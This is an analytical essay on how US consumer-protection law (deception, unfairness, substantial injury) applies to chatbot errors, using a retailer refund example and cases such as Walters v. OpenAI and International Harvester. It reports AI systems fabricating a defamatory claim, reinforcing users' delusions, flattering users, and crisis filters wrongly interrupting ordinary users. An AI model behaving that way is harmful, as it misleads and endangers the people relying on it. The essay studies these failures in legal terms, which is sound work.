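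The participants read one or two of ten medical scenarios, chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models on average named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the fourth group at choosing the course of action and worse at naming conditions. The fourth group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

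Florida's example of two people who got opposite advice about a brain haemorrhage appears to come from this study. Both told GPT-4o that they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign, so missing information may explain the difference better than chance does. If a court judged each answer separately, the advice to lie down would be dangerously wrong no matter how often GPT-4o gave it. But a court that judged the overall pattern of answers could learn almost nothing from two conversations about how often GPT-4o gives such advice.

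The study also shows why grading answers isn't enough. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but participants included one in their final answers only about half as often. Net impression concerns what consumers take away, so a count of false answers can miss people whom a partly correct answer left with the wrong idea. A company isn't responsible for every such misunderstanding, but it is hard to blame readers for choosing badly when a model typically lists two possible conditions and only a third of its suggestions are right.

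Companies that test with simulated customers could misjudge how much results vary among real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a model playing the patient, 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario were either right about the course of action in all ten trials or wrong in all ten. Results with real people varied much more. The researchers tested models from 2024 on written scenarios instead of real patients, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products. Their warning about testing with simulated users is more likely to hold, although newer models may imitate patients better.

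### Judging automated messages by their results

The law professor Lauren Willis anticipated many of these problems in *Deception by Design* (2020). She argued that online marketing tailored to each person by software makes the usual ways of proving deception obsolete. Judges and experts can examine an advertisement, but not thousands of versions of it. Surveys fail too, because respondents aren't the people the software selected, and they don't see the marketing at the moment it selected.

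She proposes examining what customers believed when they dealt with the business. If they had false beliefs about something material to the transaction, a court would presume that the business that benefited had caused those beliefs, unless it could show that they came from somewhere else. Alternatively, a court could treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair, whoever caused it. Either rule would reward companies for designing their software to leave customers with accurate beliefs.

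Applied to the retailer, this avoids the argument over which message to judge. Suppose a survey finds that 4% of the customers who asked the chatbot about refunds, or 8,000 people, believe a false rule. Of these, 1,000 got a false answer, and the other 7,000 misread a correct answer or remembered another shop's rule. Under Willis's presumption, the retailer would have to explain all 8,000. The ECM case instead compared people who saw the label with people who didn't. By that method, if 10% of similar customers who never used the chatbot also believed a false rule, the chatbot more than halved the number of confused customers. But it still misinformed 1,000 people, some of whom would have known the right rule if they had never asked.

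Her proposal also fits some refund questions badly. A customer who asks after buying the boots did not enter the transaction with a false belief, even though the false answer later costs her the refund. The practical problem that worried Willis is smaller when a question has one correct answer, because the retailer or the FTC could use software to sort all 200,000 replies and have staff check a sample. It remains serious for open-ended advice, where people would disagree about which replies were misleading.

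### What would settle the choice

Whether the law should count the people misled or measure the share misled is a legal question. Logs showing how many customers got a false answer and surveys showing what customers believed can't settle it. A court would have to answer it in a case where the choice changes the result, such as one in which customers lost money using an unadvertised chatbot with a low error rate.

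What a court examines will probably depend on the type of suit. When one customer sues under a state statute, the court would naturally judge the answer she received, but the pattern of answers matters more when an agency asks for an order covering future ones. Florida's case depends so heavily on OpenAI's marketing that the court may decide how to treat advertising and answers together without deciding how to treat a false answer on its own. An individual refund claim would raise that question directly, but few customers would spend thousands of dollars in legal fees to recover the price of a pair of boots.

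The FTC could act sooner by explaining, in the final version of its 2026 proposed statement, how it will count false answers from a company's own customer-service chatbot. A policy statement would not bind judges, but they already give great weight to the agency's judgment about what misleads consumers. The most defensible rule would treat any false answer about the terms of a sale as deceptive, however rare, and use the error rate to decide whether to sue and how large a penalty to seek. State legislatures would have to limit private suits similarly, for example by letting a customer who received a rare false answer recover only the money she lost.

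## What reasonable users expect, and whether warnings change it

However a court counts false answers, it still has to decide whether a reasonable consumer would have believed them. AI companies argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, so reasonable users know to check the answers and very few are misled by false ones. Their critics reply that most people trust a fluent, specific answer, so a confident false one misleads them much as a false price tag would.

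People know that newspapers print mistakes and still believe the football scores. In the same way, a customer may agree that chatbots sometimes make mistakes and still believe a shop's chatbot when it tells her she has 30 days to return her boots.

### Reliance and expectation

Suppose again that a wrong answer about sale returns costs a customer $60 on average, and that checking the returns page would take her five minutes, which she values at $1.25. Checking is worthwhile for her if the chatbot gets more than about 2% of these questions wrong. If she thinks it gets 1% wrong, she expects to lose 60 cents by not checking, so she sensibly skips it. If she knew the true rate was 3%, she would expect to lose $1.80 and would check.

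This customer knows that the chatbot is fallible and relies on it anyway, without being careless. Her mistake is thinking the error rate is below 2% when it is above that. An observer could not tell her apart from a customer who correctly guessed 3% but valued five minutes at more than $1.80. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinize answers in real conversations, separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Chat records contain what users type next but are little evidence of what they believe.

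Many chat windows warn that the chatbot can make mistakes. This warning doesn't help a user decide whether to rely on an answer, because it is equally true at an error rate of 0.1% and at 10%.

The customer's general caution may not protect the shop anyway. If she allows for a 3% chance of error, she is still 97% sure that she has 30 days, because the shop gave her a false answer. Users' knowledge that AI makes mistakes matters more for a general assistant, where the dispute is usually over how reliable the developer led people to think the product was.

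### What providers tell users

Developers' advertising conflicts with their terms of service. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted GPT-5 in August 2025 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The Florida Attorney General quotes this line in the state's complaint, which also reproduces social media posts promoting ChatGPT for managing health care and cites OpenAI's statement that its agent beat people at realistic data analysis "by a significant margin".

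The terms of service are much more cautious. ICLE collected these warnings from six providers:

| Provider | What it tells users |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answers may not always be accurate, and users must evaluate them |
| Anthropic | Answers may contain material inaccuracies even if they look accurate, and users should confirm them independently |
| Google | Gemini may be inaccurate, and users should not rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice |
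| Grok | Users should do their own research and not treat answers as truth |
| DeepSeek | Answers are for reference only and are not professional advice |
| Gab | Users are responsible for judging accuracy |

ICLE argues that these detailed warnings outweigh broad slogans, and that no reasonable consumer would expect perfect accuracy when no major provider promises it. ICLE is right about perfect accuracy, but few people expect perfection from anything. The dispute is over how accurate consumers expect the product to be, and none of these warnings gives a number.

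The instruction to confirm everything is also hard to reconcile with the reason people use the product, because a subscriber who confirms every answer does most of the work she was paying to avoid. The FTC wrote in 1983 that offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose. A company that promotes an assistant for health questions can't easily argue that a reasonable customer would take its answers as mere suggestions.

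The slogan about experts is harder to assess. Sayyed dismisses a similar line as puffery, but the FTC rejected a puffery defence in a 1978 case about a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because the seller's other exaggerated claims made the slogan more believable. The FTC also generally treats a claim of expert opinion as a claim of fact, since consumers can normally rely on experts. A developer that calls its model an expert therefore weakens its argument that users should have discounted the answers. But experts also make mistakes, so the slogan alone doesn't imply any particular error rate.

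### When a disclaimer works

Small print may not correct a prominent false impression, as the case of the mailed cheques showed. Litton, which made microwave ovens, advertised a survey of independent service technicians and stated in fine print that the survey covered only agencies authorized by Litton. The FTC found that fine print inadequate, but it accepted a small-print note that the technicians serviced "Litton and one other brand", because that qualification mattered much less.

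The maker of Listerine admitted that its mouthwash would not absolutely prevent colds, but then promised fewer colds. The FTC held that this formal admission did not correct the false message. A chat window has much the same problem when it displays "answers may contain mistakes" above confidently worded answers.

Some disclaimers do work. In a 1973 case about a contest, the FTC excused a possibly misleading headline because nobody could enter without reading the text that corrected it. Three years later, a federal appeals court rejected the FTC's view that no added wording could make the slogan "Instant Tax Refund" acceptable.

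These cases suggest that the position and content of a chatbot's warning matter more than whether it has one. Hardly anyone reads the terms of service, and even Sayyed, who criticizes most of the 2026 proposed statement, agrees that a disclaimer buried there is inadequate. A line beside the text box is visible, but it is the same for every question. The shop would be better protected if the reply warned that sale goods might have a shorter period and linked to the rule. The customer would have to read that warning to get her answer, as the contest entrants did, and it would address the point the chatbot might get wrong.

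The rule on targeted groups also affects how much a warning counts. In a 1964 toy case, the FTC adopted a finding that children are too young and inexperienced to expect exaggeration. In a 1970s case, sellers offered trips abroad for a non-existent "operation", and their claims could lead seriously ill people to give up conventional treatment. The FTC takes doctors' professional knowledge into account when it interprets prescription drug advertisements.

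A developer's claim that it offers a general assistant and targets no particular group is less convincing if it runs separate campaigns for particular groups. Florida's complaint includes posts in which OpenAI assures parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and others in which it presents ChatGPT as a tool for children. For claims like these, a court could ask how an ordinary 13-year-old would understand "may be inaccurate". A company selling a similar model only to hospitals could expect its warnings to count for more.

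### Where the 91% figure comes from

The FTC's 2026 proposed statement relied on a claim that consumers accept AI answers without checking them over 90% of the time. Sayyed points out that the claim came from a March 2026 Forbes article, whose headline put the share of users who don't fact-check AI at 91%. The underlying research, Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), measured something narrower.

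Anthropic took 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 on Claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and used another AI model to mark which of 11 behaviours, including fact-checking, each one showed. If 91% showed no fact-checking, about 885 conversations showed some.

The 91% is a share of conversations, so it does not show what share of users never check or what share of answers go unchecked. Some conversations, such as a request for a birthday poem, contain nothing to check. The method also misses anyone who checks an answer in another browser tab or against what they already know, as Anthropic acknowledges. The 91% therefore probably overstates how often people accept claims on trust.

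Other features of the sample have the opposite effect. Anthropic studied only conversations with several exchanges, which excludes people who ask one question about a refund and leave. Users who built on earlier replies were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not, so people with quick questions may check answers even less. Anthropic also believes its users are more comfortable with AI than the general public.

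In the study, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude produced a finished item such as a document or an app. If the overall rate was 9%, users checked facts in roughly 6% of these conversations and 9.5% of the rest. Polished work may discourage scrutiny, although Anthropic notes that these users might be testing the result elsewhere or might need factual precision less.

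The FTC's word "accept" therefore goes beyond the evidence, and even a perfect count of unchecked answers would not show what users expected.

### Experiments on tone, uncertainty and warnings

Unlike conversation records, experiments can vary what people see and measure how they respond. The research on tone mostly supports the critics of AI companies. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which coherent, confident writing created an illusion of competence. People also tended to trust answers with references, even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant, and lost trust once they checked the references. A false answer with three citations may therefore create the kind of prominent impression that a general warning fails to correct.

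*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reviews studies that highlighted doubtful parts of an answer or added phrases expressing doubt, and reports that only some kinds of these expressions of uncertainty helped people rely on the model appropriately.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment that shows how such signals can backfire. People made decisions with a model's help and saw its uncertainty in one of several forms:

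- When the display marked uncertainty on individual pieces of words, people agreed with the AI more often overall, and there was no sign that they got better at spotting its errors.
- When it marked uncertainty on the relationships that the answer asserted, people clicked fewer links, did fewer web searches and said they relied on the AI more. They did not agree with it more often.
- When it gave one level of uncertainty for the whole answer, people became less confident in their own final answers.

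The second result should worry an operator that hopes to reduce its liability by flagging doubtful statements. Customers may rely on the flags instead of checking. A flag on one sentence also suggests that the unflagged sentences are safe, so a false unflagged sentence could be more misleading than if nothing had been flagged.

There is less evidence on plain disclaimers. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice about finance, health and AI, which produced 378 sets of ratings. On a five-point scale of how much the disclaimer had influenced them, ratings averaged 3.12 for paragraphs with no disclaimer, 3.23 with a small one at the end, 3.40 with a bold one at the end and 3.26 with a banner at the top. The differences were not statistically significant.

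The 3.12 came from people who had seen no disclaimer, so the question did not measure the effect of one. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect, and nobody in it used a chatbot or had anything at stake. Still, one participant made a suggestive comment, saying that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased their confidence in it. People also trusted health advice most, at 4.15 out of 5 against 3.84 for the AI paragraphs, which fits the concern about ill users.

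A useful warning should make people doubt false answers more than true ones. Suppose 90% of the shop's customers believe whatever the chatbot tells them about sale returns, and a new warning cuts this to 70% for true and false answers alike. The warning stops 60 of the 300 customers who get a false answer from believing it, but also 1,940 of the 9,700 who get a correct one. It makes customers more cautious without helping them tell which answers to doubt, and the chatbot becomes less useful to the shop. A reply that expresses doubt only where the model is likely to be wrong could avoid this, if the model can estimate its uncertainty well enough.

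### Walters v. OpenAI

The clearest ruling on how much a chatbot's warnings matter comes from a defamation case in Georgia. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun news site AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarized the parts of the complaint he pasted in. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and it replied that it could not open the document. After two more attempts, it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The real complaint contained no such accusation.

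Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found within about 90 minutes that this was false, and he never published it. Walters sued, and OpenAI asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial (*Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2024). According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI had pointed to its disclaimers and suggested that "probabilistic" outputs can never really be statements of fact.

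That second argument goes too far, because if the way software chose its words determined whether they were misleading, no chatbot could ever mislead anyone. A weather forecast that gives a 70% chance of rain shows the reader its uncertainty, but a chatbot that writes "30 days" gives no sign that the answer is uncertain.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, on narrower grounds. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as "actual facts". He knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and OpenAI had repeatedly warned him about errors. ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the foundation sued. According to ABA Journal, OpenAI's expert described the output as full of "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags".

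Only part of this reasoning carries over to consumer protection law. Cason asked about a reader like Riehl, a journalist who knew both the technology and the foundation, but the FTC would ask about an ordinary member of the audience. It would not have to show that anyone believed the answer. The most telling warnings in the case were also specific to the question, whereas a shop's customer who reads "You have 30 days" gets no hint that the chatbot was not drawing on the returns policy.

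Cason also relied on Walters's admission that he had suffered no actual damages, and on his failure to offer evidence that OpenAI had fallen below the standard of a careful publisher. Walters argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. Cason answered that this would make developers liable for every error, however careful they were. That reasoning helps OpenAI against a claim of carelessness, but it doesn't help a company accused of deception, because the law doesn't require fault for deception.

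AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) argues that the ruling encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to verify what a chatbot tells them. In a post on his blog, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, there is little left to litigate, though he thinks so weak a case offers only limited lessons. If a one-sentence warning protects a developer as well as an expensive improvement in accuracy does, most developers will choose the warning. Courts would preserve more of the incentive AEI values if they followed the part of Judge Cason's reasoning that depended on what ChatGPT had told Riehl about his particular request.

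### What a survey would have to ask

Surveys can prove what an advertisement implies, and a similar survey could show what users expect of a particular product. Suppose a developer advertises its assistant as "a medical expert for your family" and warns of mistakes in a line under the text box. The developer's own tests show that the assistant gets 5% of questions about doses of common medicines wrong.

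The survey would need at least three randomly chosen groups of people who use such assistants or might buy one. One group would see the real advertisement and the real chat window. Another would see the same material without the word "expert", and a third would see the real advertisement and a chat window without the warning. The first two groups together would show the effect of the claim, and the first and third would show the effect of the warning. Each participant would answer four questions:

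1. What, if anything, does this material tell you about how the assistant answers health questions? An open question comes first so that the survey doesn't put an idea into people's heads.
2. If 100 people asked it for the right dose of a common medicine, how many would get a wrong answer? People could also say that they don't know.
3. Here is one of its answers. How likely is it to be right, and what would you do next? Some of the answers would be false. The two halves of the question keep belief apart from behaviour.
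4. How many wrong answers in 100 would make you check every dose elsewhere?

The fourth question helps show whether a mistaken answer to the second matters. If the true figure is five errors, someone who expects four and would start checking at three is mistaken, but she would check either way. Someone who expects one error and would start checking at three has a false belief that affects what she does, which is close to the legal test of materiality.

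Suppose 40% of the first group have such a belief, against 15% of the group that never saw the word "expert". The advertisement would then account for a difference of 25 percentage points. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 6 points, so even the low end of about 19 points would exceed several of the shares that the FTC or a court has accepted as a significant minority. If the group without the warning answered the same way as the first group, the developer could hardly argue that its warning had corrected the impression.

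The other 15% are harder to deal with because they may have got their optimism from news stories, friends or a competitor's marketing, so a developer that advertised nothing could say it had not caused their beliefs. The FTC faced a similar problem in a 1976 case about unmarked craft goods in Alaskan shops. It alleged that tourists would assume local native people had made the goods by hand, but dismissed the complaint for lack of evidence that buyers thought so, while adding that "elaborate proof" was not necessary. If a developer advertised nothing, the survey would have to compare the real chat window with a plainer version to find out whether the design itself makes people expect more accuracy than they get.

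Survey participants would also read the warning more carefully than regular users who have seen it hundreds of times. Researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting existing users and not drawing attention to the warning. A developer could run the same survey before launching its advertising. If it learned that its customers expected one wrong dose in 100 when it had already measured five in 100, it could no longer claim not to know that they needed to be told.

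## When a rare harm counts as substantial injury

To prove unfairness, the FTC or a state must show substantial injury, regardless of what users believed about a chatbot. This is difficult when the product harms very few of its users. The FTC addressed this problem most fully in *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984), a case about tractors.

### Tractors that sprayed hot fuel

International Harvester made about 1.3 million gasoline tractors from 1939 onwards, with the fuel tank just above and behind the engine. The fuel could get hot enough to boil, and the sealed tank held it under pressure. If a driver loosened the cap, fuel could shoot out and fall back on the driver. In one company test it rose twenty feet. An engine spark or hot exhaust could set the fuel alight. The FTC had evidence of more than 90 such incidents. Twelve people suffered serious burns and one of them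 died. Two other deaths may have had the same cause.

The company began to receive reports in 1955, and the FTC held that by 1963 the company had a duty to warn. That year the company told buyers of new models not to open a hot tank, and in 1976 it printed the same advice on a decal, but neither warning mentioned that fuel might erupt. In 1980 it finally wrote to about 630,000 customers, describing the danger and offering a free cap that prevented it.

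The commissioners decided that the company's silence had not been deceptive. Anyone who sells a tractor implies that it is reasonably fit for use and free of gross safety hazards. That implied claim was true, because there had been twelve burns among 1.3 million tractors in more than forty years, or about one per 108,000 tractors. The company had said nothing specifically about erupting fuel. The FTC does not treat such a "pure omission" as deceptive, because buyers may hold mistaken beliefs about anything, and correcting all of them would take up the whole advertisement.

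The commissioners nevertheless found the failure to warn unfair. Because unfairness requires the agency to weigh costs and benefits, they thought it could safely apply more broadly than deception. They found that very severe harm to a few people was enough to count as substantial injury. The 1980 programme had cost about $2.8 million, or $4.40 per customer, which they considered modest compared with the injuries an earlier warning could have prevented. They would not put a price on a life, but they also did not want a company to spend millions to prevent "a bruised elbow". They issued no order because the company had by then fixed the problem and stopped making gasoline tractors.

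Commissioner Patricia Bailey agreed that the company's silence was unfair but thought it was also deceptive. She pointed out that if 130 farmers had been burned or killed instead of a dozen, the rate would still have been only 0.01%, and the majority might still have found no deception. She would have asked whether the company could foresee the accident, since the danger was present whenever a farmer used the tractor. The majority replied that companies can't use a rule based on risk without probability, and that forty years of accidents were the best measure of that probability.

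The majority had the better argument for tractors, but that argument is harder to apply to language models, because developers replace them long before anyone could compile such a record. The majority said it would use the best indirect evidence where no record exists, which for a new model would be test results.

The tractor decision is of limited help to AI companies. A developer that stays silent about a one-in-a-million danger has probably not deceived anyone, but it may still have acted unfairly. The shop in the refund example can't use the decision to show that its chatbot was fit for answering questions about returns, because the chatbot misstates the return period to 3% of those who ask, an error rate more than 3,000 times the tractors' injury rate.

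### Small, speculative and likely harms

The 1980 letter on unfairness, which the FTC attached to its International Harvester tractor decision, excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms" from substantial injury. Under the letter, an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to many people or creates a significant risk of concrete harm to a few.

If a wrong answer costs $60 on average, the shop's 300 wrong answers cost its customers $18,000 a month, which is a small harm to a fair number of people. The same $18,000 could be a loss of one cent to each of 1.8 million people, which looks trivial to every one of them. The FTC has never set the point at which a small harm becomes trivial, and the total alone can't determine it.

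A rare harm is not necessarily speculative. The burns were very rare, but the company's own tests had shown how they happened, and the FTC could name the victims. A fear that relying on chatbots will weaken people's memories in twenty years is speculative, even if the harm would affect everyone. The letter also says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, though the FTC might consider it in an extreme case with clear tangible injury. So a user's attachment to a chatbot would probably not count, but losing a job or ending up in hospital because of it could. A false answer is not an injury in itself either, and treating it as one would raise the free speech objection.

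Under the statute, a practice can also be unfair if it is "likely to cause" substantial injury. Suppose a new model has a one in ten million chance of seriously injuring each person who uses it, and 100 million people will use it. Each person is extremely unlikely to be injured, but the expected number of injuries is ten, and the chance that nobody gets hurt is about 1 in 22,000.

A company would argue that "likely" means probable in ordinary English, and that a one-in-ten-million chance is highly improbable. An agency would reply that the statute concerns injury to "consumers", in the plural, from a practice, and that this practice will almost certainly injure some of them. The agency's reading fits the statute's wording better, but on that reading nearly every mass-market product, including kitchen knives, is likely to injure somebody. "Likely" then excludes very little, leaving the weighing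 of benefits to distinguish unfair practices from ordinary products.

The tractor case did not depend on likely harm, because the burns had already happened. The FTC noted in that case that most unfairness cases involve completed harms, although a likely harm can be enough. When there are actual victims, the FTC will usually prefer to rely on them, particularly after its own judge dismissed the LabMD case for lack of proven harm.

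### When the user's own act comes between

A false answer rarely hurts anyone until a person acts on it. The shop's customer is harmed only if she waits until the third week to send back her boots, just as the farmer was harmed only if he loosened the cap. The leading decision on such intervening acts is the Ninth Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Neovi, Inc.* (Judge McKeown, 2010), which concerned a website called Qchex.

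Qchex created valid cheques from any bank details a user entered, and did little to check that the account belonged to that user. Over six years it froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 cheques worth over $402 million, more than half the total value drawn through the site. Banks and victims made thousands of complaints, and the FTC was among the victims.

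Qchex argued that its users had created the cheques. McKeown answered that by this logic a publisher does not create books, because an author has to write them first. More than one party can cause the same injury. A company is responsible for its own part if the injury was a "predictable consequence" of what it did, and the FTC need not prove that the company actually knew of the harm. The court said that Qchex's unfair practice was creating and delivering the unverified cheques itself, and that it was not punishing Qchex for helping criminals.

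A developer whose model writes a harmful reply to a user's message is in a similar position. Even so, OpenAI has raised two defences in a suit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. According to PolitiFact, the company said that Adam had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken its terms, which forbid using it for suicide or self-harm. The family's suit isn't an FTC case, but a state would face the same defences.

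The second defence looks weak under *Neovi*. OpenAI publishes estimates of how many of its users show signs of planning suicide, so it can hardly call such conversations unpredictable. The first defence is much stronger. The Ninth Circuit held that Qchex could not excuse itself by saying that somebody else would have defrauded the same victims, but if an illness would have led to the same death without ChatGPT, the chatbot may not have contributed to the injury at all. Nobody can observe what would have happened to one person without the chatbot, so an agency would have to compare groups of people.

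### Users, rate and severity

A product's expected harm is its number of users times the rate at which it injures them times the severity of each injury. For the shop, 10,000 customers × 3% × $60 gives the $18,000 a month. For the tractors, 1.3 million × 1 in 108,000 gives twelve people with severe burns. If ChatGPT seriously injured users at the tractors' rate, it would injure about 7,400 of the 800 million people who used it weekly in October 2025.

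The choice of unit can make the same harm look larger or smaller. International Harvester described its record as one incident per 500 million hours of tractor operation, which sounds far safer than one serious burn per 108,000 tractors. A developer can report bad replies per message, per conversation or per user. The product of the three numbers stays the same as long as the rate and the count use the same unit.

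The most useful starting figures for general assistants are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which are severe disturbances of thinking and mood. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, among 800 million weekly users, these percentages amount to 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

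The number of weekly users has since grown. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million in February, and Sacra, which researches companies for investors, reports 1.2 billion in November. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer percentages. If the old ones still held, 1.8 million users a week would now show signs of suicidal planning and 840,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania.

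These figures count people at risk, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been in crisis even if chatbots did not exist, and some may be alive because of a good reply.

These estimates are rough even as counts of people at risk. OpenAI warned that they might change materially, and that it had to accept some false alarms to find most of the people in danger. Suppose the true share were 0.10%, and the company's software caught 80% of those people and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else. The reported share would be 0.15%, and almost half of the people flagged would not be at risk.

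Estimating harm from risk also requires knowing how many of these people receive a bad reply and how many of those suffer an injury they would otherwise have avoided. The table starts from 1.2 million users a week and uses guesses for both numbers.

| Guess | At-risk users who get a bad reply | Share of those whom the reply injures | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | Fewer than 1 |
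| Middle | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | About 62 |
| High | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,100 |

The highest answer is 5,000 times the lowest, while estimates of how many people use ChatGPT differ far less. A state that multiplies OpenAI's percentages by its user numbers and presents the result to a judge has therefore measured only the part that is easiest to measure.

There is some evidence on the first guess. OpenAI estimated that an updated model had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it didn't say what the rate had been. A fall from 10% to 3.5% would leave 42,000 of the 1.2 million with a substandard reply each week, and a fall from 1% to 0.35% would leave 4,200. OpenAI also tested the models on more than 1,000 conversations that it chose because models tend to fail on them. Automated grading found that the new model met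 the standards 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous one, but the remaining 9% is a poor guide to ordinary use. Human experts who graded such replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

An August 2026 test by Transluce, an outside evaluator of AI systems, also found large improvements. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 invented users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. The newer models almost never endorsed suicide. Many of the invented users were difficult cases by design, so these rates can't fill in the table either. They do show that much of the harm, whatever its size, depended on choices developers could change.

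The second guess, how often a bad reply causes an injury, is much harder to replace with data. A study could give some at-risk users a safer model before others and compare what happens to the two groups. Suppose that one in 1,000 at-risk users suffers a serious injury in a given month and that the safer model would reduce this by a tenth. The study would need about 1.5 million at-risk users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need hospital and death records, because chat logs don't show what happened after someone closed the window. Comparing the replies is far easier, and a court may have to accept that comparison together with clinical evidence about which replies are dangerous.

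### Whether a user can avoid an error she can't see

An injury counts only if consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. The shop's customer can't tell the false answer from a true one by reading it, but she could avoid the loss by checking the returns page every time.

The best argument for the companies starts from the 1980 letter, in which the FTC said it relies on people to make their own choices and does not aim to second-guess them. The tractors had a hidden danger that no farmer would have imagined, but most people have heard that chatbots make things up. The chat window also displays a warning, and the returns page is a click away. On this argument, someone who doesn't check that page has chosen to take the risk.

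The tractor decision is also the best answer to this argument. The drivers could have prevented every one of the accidents by leaving the cap alone, as the manuals instructed. But the FTC held that avoiding an injury depends on understanding why the precaution is necessary as well as knowing what to do. One farmer had opened caps "many, many" times without trouble. Another loosened the cap several times a day because the hissing annoyed him. A customer who has had ten correct answers in a row has much the same reason to stop worrying, and a notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" is about as informative as a decal warning against opening a hot tank, since neither explains how bad the result could be.

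For a customer who values the five minutes at $1.25, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above about 2%. The shop can find out the rate from its logs, but she can't, and below 2% checking wouldn't make sense even if she knew the rate. The rarer an error is, the less reasonable it is to expect customers to check for it. A company with a very low error rate has a good argument that the injury is too small to matter, but a poor argument that its customers should have caught the error.

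Qchex also argued that its victims could have recovered their money from their banks. McKeown rejected this because some people would never have noticed the withdrawal, and the rest had to spend time, effort and money getting it reversed. So the shop can't claim that the injury was avoidable merely because its customers could have argued with the manager.

The argument for the user is strongest when the user is ill. A person in a manic state who asks whether strangers are sending her secret messages is in no condition to notice that the reply is feeding the delusion. The 1980 letter gives "undue influence" over very susceptible people, such as selling fraudulent cures to cancer patients, as an example of unfairness. But it limits the example to conduct close to coercion, and a developer whose model flatters everyone hasn't singled out the sick in that way.

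OpenAI could argue that parents can prevent harm to teenagers through the parental controls it introduced in September 2025. That argument works only for parents who know that their child uses ChatGPT and that the controls exist. OpenAI called families' response to the controls encouraging but gave no numbers. The share of teenagers' accounts linked to a parent would be strong evidence for or against the argument.

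A shop could settle the dispute in its own case with a cheap, month-long test. It could show half its customers the usual warning and the other half a line saying that about 3 in 100 answers about sale returns are wrong, with a link to the policy. If the second group opened the link much more often and sent back fewer items late, the usual warning had left people unable to protect themselves. If both groups behaved alike, the shop would have good evidence that customers had already allowed for the risk, or at least that telling them more would not have helped.

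### Which benefits to weigh

The last element is whether the benefits outweigh the harm. As with the shop's chatbot, the result can depend on whether a court weighs the benefits and harms of the whole product, as developers want, or compares the product with a version that has one more safeguard, as their critics want.

The case for weighing the whole product starts from the fact that, in hindsight, somebody can always name a precaution that would have prevented an accident. The developer might have faced a hundred such proposals, and adopting all of them could have ruined the product for hundreds of millions of other users, who are not in the courtroom. Safeguards in this field do misfire. OpenAI describes its aim as connecting signs of danger "without overreacting in ordinary conversations", which acknowledges that the two goals conflict.

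Hardly any widely used product would ever be unfair if its whole value were weighed against the harm. In the tractor case, the FTC compared the company's silence with sending a warning, and the only benefit it counted was the money saved by staying silent, not the tractors' usefulness to farmers. Similarly, nobody proposes to abolish ChatGPT because of its worst conversations, so the value of its billion good ones doesn't belong in the comparison.

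A court has to measure harms and benefits on the same basis. If it counts the total harm, it has to weigh that against the total benefit. If the question is whether to add a safeguard, only the harm that safeguard would prevent counts. An agency that weighed every injury in the record against the price of a single filter would exaggerate its case.

Suppose a developer could add software that recognizes a user in crisis and replaces the normal reply with information about getting help. Each week it would catch 90% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning, or 1.08 million people, and wrongly interrupt 1% of everyone else, or about 8 million people, perhaps novelists and nursing students. If each mistaken interruption cost 10 cents in annoyance and lost time, the total would be about $800,000 a week. Few people would object to paying that to prevent one serious injury every week.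 If the software prevented only one serious injury in ten years, the cost would be over $400 million, and there would surely be better ways to spend the money. The FTC said in 1984 that it gives consumers the benefit of the doubt in close cases about physical safety, which would help an agency in a case between these two but not in the second.

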